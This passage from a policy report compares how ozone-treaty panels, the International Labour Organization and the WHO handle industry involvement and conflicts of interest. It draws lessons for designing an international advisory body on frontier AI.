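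The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The panel's advice made these dates seem achievable, but it wasn't the only reason governments adopted them. The evidence of damage to the ozone layer became much stronger over the same years, and DuPont, the largest producer, had already announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

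A producer that gains from a ban still has a reason to recommend its own substitute. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Hydrocarbons could have replaced CFCs in many household refrigerators, but they were cheap and hard to patent. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016. Both commercial interest and safety concerns contributed to the delay, because hydrocarbons burn easily.

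Consultants also have conflicts of interest. Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair of the committee on fire suppression, told the UNEP Ozone Secretariat that he is a vice-president of a consulting company whose work for governments and businesses includes halon, a firefighting chemical that the treaty controls. Marta Pizano, who co-chairs the committee on the pesticide methyl bromide, disclosed that she often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. People with such jobs may be the ones who understand the chemicals.

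Governments responded by setting rules rather than excluding industry. A decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat calls it "essential to avoid even the appearance of any conflict", and members now renew their declarations of interest every year. These declarations are public, unlike those of the UN Panel. Andreas Schäffer and other scientists proposed similar rules for a new UN panel on chemicals. *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023) lists their proposals. The scientists wanted regular audits but warned against confusing financial or political conflicts with legitimate interests.

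On frontier AI, governments have not agreed on a goal comparable to ending the use of CFCs, so a panel would have to discuss whether to restrict a model as well as how. A developer has no substitute to sell if governments forbid it to release its best model. Companies that sell security software or test models gain from strict rules and could challenge a developer's claim that a safeguard is impossible, but they would also have a reason to recommend more testing than necessary. The ozone approach is therefore much better suited to questions such as how to protect a model from theft or design a shutdown mechanism, where engineers from different companies can try one another's solutions, than to decisions about releasing a model.

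### Labour: two governments, one employer, one worker

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives companies more formal power than any of the other bodies. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote individually, so the employer and worker delegates can vote against their own government. The government must choose these two delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. If it sends only one of them, that delegate may speak but not vote.

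Governments adopted this arrangement in 1919, when strikes and the Russian revolution had made them anxious about unrest. The American union leader Samuel Gompers, who chaired the commission that designed the organisation, wanted governments to have only one vote. Supporters of two votes replied that governments would have to carry out the agreements, so they needed enough influence to accept the results.

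A labour convention needs a two-thirds majority, so employers cannot pass or block one alone. If an AI body with 60 member states copied this system, it would have 240 delegates, of whom 120 would represent governments, 60 would represent companies and 60 would be whoever took the workers' place. A text would need 160 votes to pass, so 81 could block it. The companies would need 21 more votes to do so, which 11 governments with two votes each could supply. The companies could also block any text by voting with the workers' replacements.

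Formal balance has not prevented serious disputes. In 2012 the employers at the International Labour Organization refused to discuss a list of countries accused of breaking labour conventions, because they disagreed with the organisation's experts about whether one convention protects the right to strike. The dispute was still unresolved in 2023, when the governing body asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. One side can therefore stop part of the organisation's work even without enough votes to defeat a text.

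The system also depends on employers and workers being independent of their governments. Western employers objected in the 1950s that the Soviet Union's employer delegates were state managers. The United States left the organisation from 1977 to 1980, partly because it thought this independence was eroding. An AI body would face the same problem with any country whose government controls its companies or unions.

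The United States and China could easily find company delegates, but most countries have no frontier developer. Their company seats would probably go to banks, telephone companies and other businesses that buy AI. This might improve the balance, since customers want reliable products and want developers to pay when something goes wrong.

The workers' place is much harder to fill.

| Candidate | Whom it could speak for | What is missing |
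|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | People whose jobs AI changes | A mandate on risks outside work |
| Consumer organisations | People who use AI products | People whom AI affects without their using it |
| Campaign groups | Their supporters | A way to measure how many people agree |
| Citizens chosen by lottery | The general public | Permanent staff and experience of bargaining |
| Developers' own employees | People who know the systems | Independence from the company |

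Trade unions come closest to the original. They have members who pay dues and can vote out their leaders, and they can impose costs on a company that ignores them. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI. But a union of writers or nurses has no special authority to say how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. A citizens' panel, with a permanent office to brief it and follow up its recommendations, would be more representative on that question. The seat could go to unions when the subject is work and to a citizens' panel when it is public safety, although members would then argue about whether an issue counted as one or the other.

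Campaign groups are the most likely to take the place by default because they already attend the meetings. Many know the subject well, but they disagree about whether to prioritize present harms or future catastrophes, and somebody would have to decide which was the "most representative".

### Health: screening partners and money

The World Health Organization decides case by case how to deal with companies, campaign groups, foundations and universities, under its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which governments adopted in 2016. The framework covers attending meetings, giving money, supplying evidence and working on projects. Staff check who owns and funds an organisation, assess the risks, and then accept, limit or refuse the contact. A public register lists the organisations involved.

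Governments wanted common rules because the WHO depended heavily on voluntary contributions, with compulsory dues covering less than a quarter of its budget. Poorer countries and health campaigners worried that companies and large foundations would set the WHO's priorities, while other governments wanted to make partnerships easier. The framework partly satisfies both groups.

The WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors bans any engagement with the tobacco and arms industries. Other companies can contribute, but generally not to a project if they have a direct commercial interest in its outcome. The WHO also doesn't accept staff on loan from companies. The same rule at the UN Panel would stop its secretariat from accepting engineers that a developer might offer for free. If a foundation isn't independent of a company, the framework treats it as a company, so a grant from OpenAI's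 non-profit arm would probably count as OpenAI's money.

It is hard to tell how well the screening works, because refusing a donation has no visible effect on the advice. The framework also does less to limit influence from foundations than from companies. The Gates Foundation is one of the WHO's largest donors and directs much of its money to particular programmes, so it can affect what the organisation works on even without a commercial motive. In 2020 the WHO's leadership helped launch a separate WHO Foundation, which raises money under its own rules, including from companies.

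A consultative body on AI could copy most of this framework without new legal powers, since any body can refuse money. The UN Panel's mandate calls only for contributions to be public. A screening rule would also settle in advance whether a developer may pay for a brief about its own kind of product, so the secretariat would not have to decide while it is short of money and has an offer to consider.

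### Which arrangement for which task

A body that needs facts from companies could use the open part of the shipping model and invite their experts to answer questions under their own names. One objection is that the experts will answer selectively, and a seat adds nothing if nobody can check the answers. Written questions would be cheaper and leave a better record. But in a meeting, experts from rival companies might correct each other, and panel members can follow up on evasive answers.

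The ozone panel is the best model for judging evidence, provided that company experts are a minority and stay out of decisions about their own products. But its success depended on companies wanting different things. If every developer gains from a finding that current AI models are safe enough to sell, a panel of their engineers may agree on it because of that shared interest rather than the evidence. An AI body would need testers and security specialists who don't depend on developers for access or income, and few exist now.

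The balanced seats used in labour bodies work well for drafting advice, where the text has to weigh burdens on one group against benefits to another. The danger is that organised groups strike a bargain at the expense of people who have no delegate. For instance, companies and unions might agree on generous retraining and leave out a safety test that would delay the product for both. Publishing a draft for comment would help, though people without a delegate are the least likely to comment.

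Companies should have no part in approving the final text, and the tobacco rule is the natural model. Delegates at the tobacco conference still repeated the industry's arguments, so exclusion may only hide its influence. That is a good reason to publish governments' contacts with companies, but not to give companies a vote, because a minister who adopts a developer's position at least has to defend it as her own.

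The WHO's screening of money applies to all four tasks. The main argument against it is that a secretariat may be too short of funds to refuse a developer's money. If it did refuse, it might not be able to pay for its own tests and would then have to rely on the developer's results. Staff who need the money will also find it hard to judge the donor impartially. Governments could let someone outside the secretariat decide which money to accept, but they would still have to replace whatever that person turned down.
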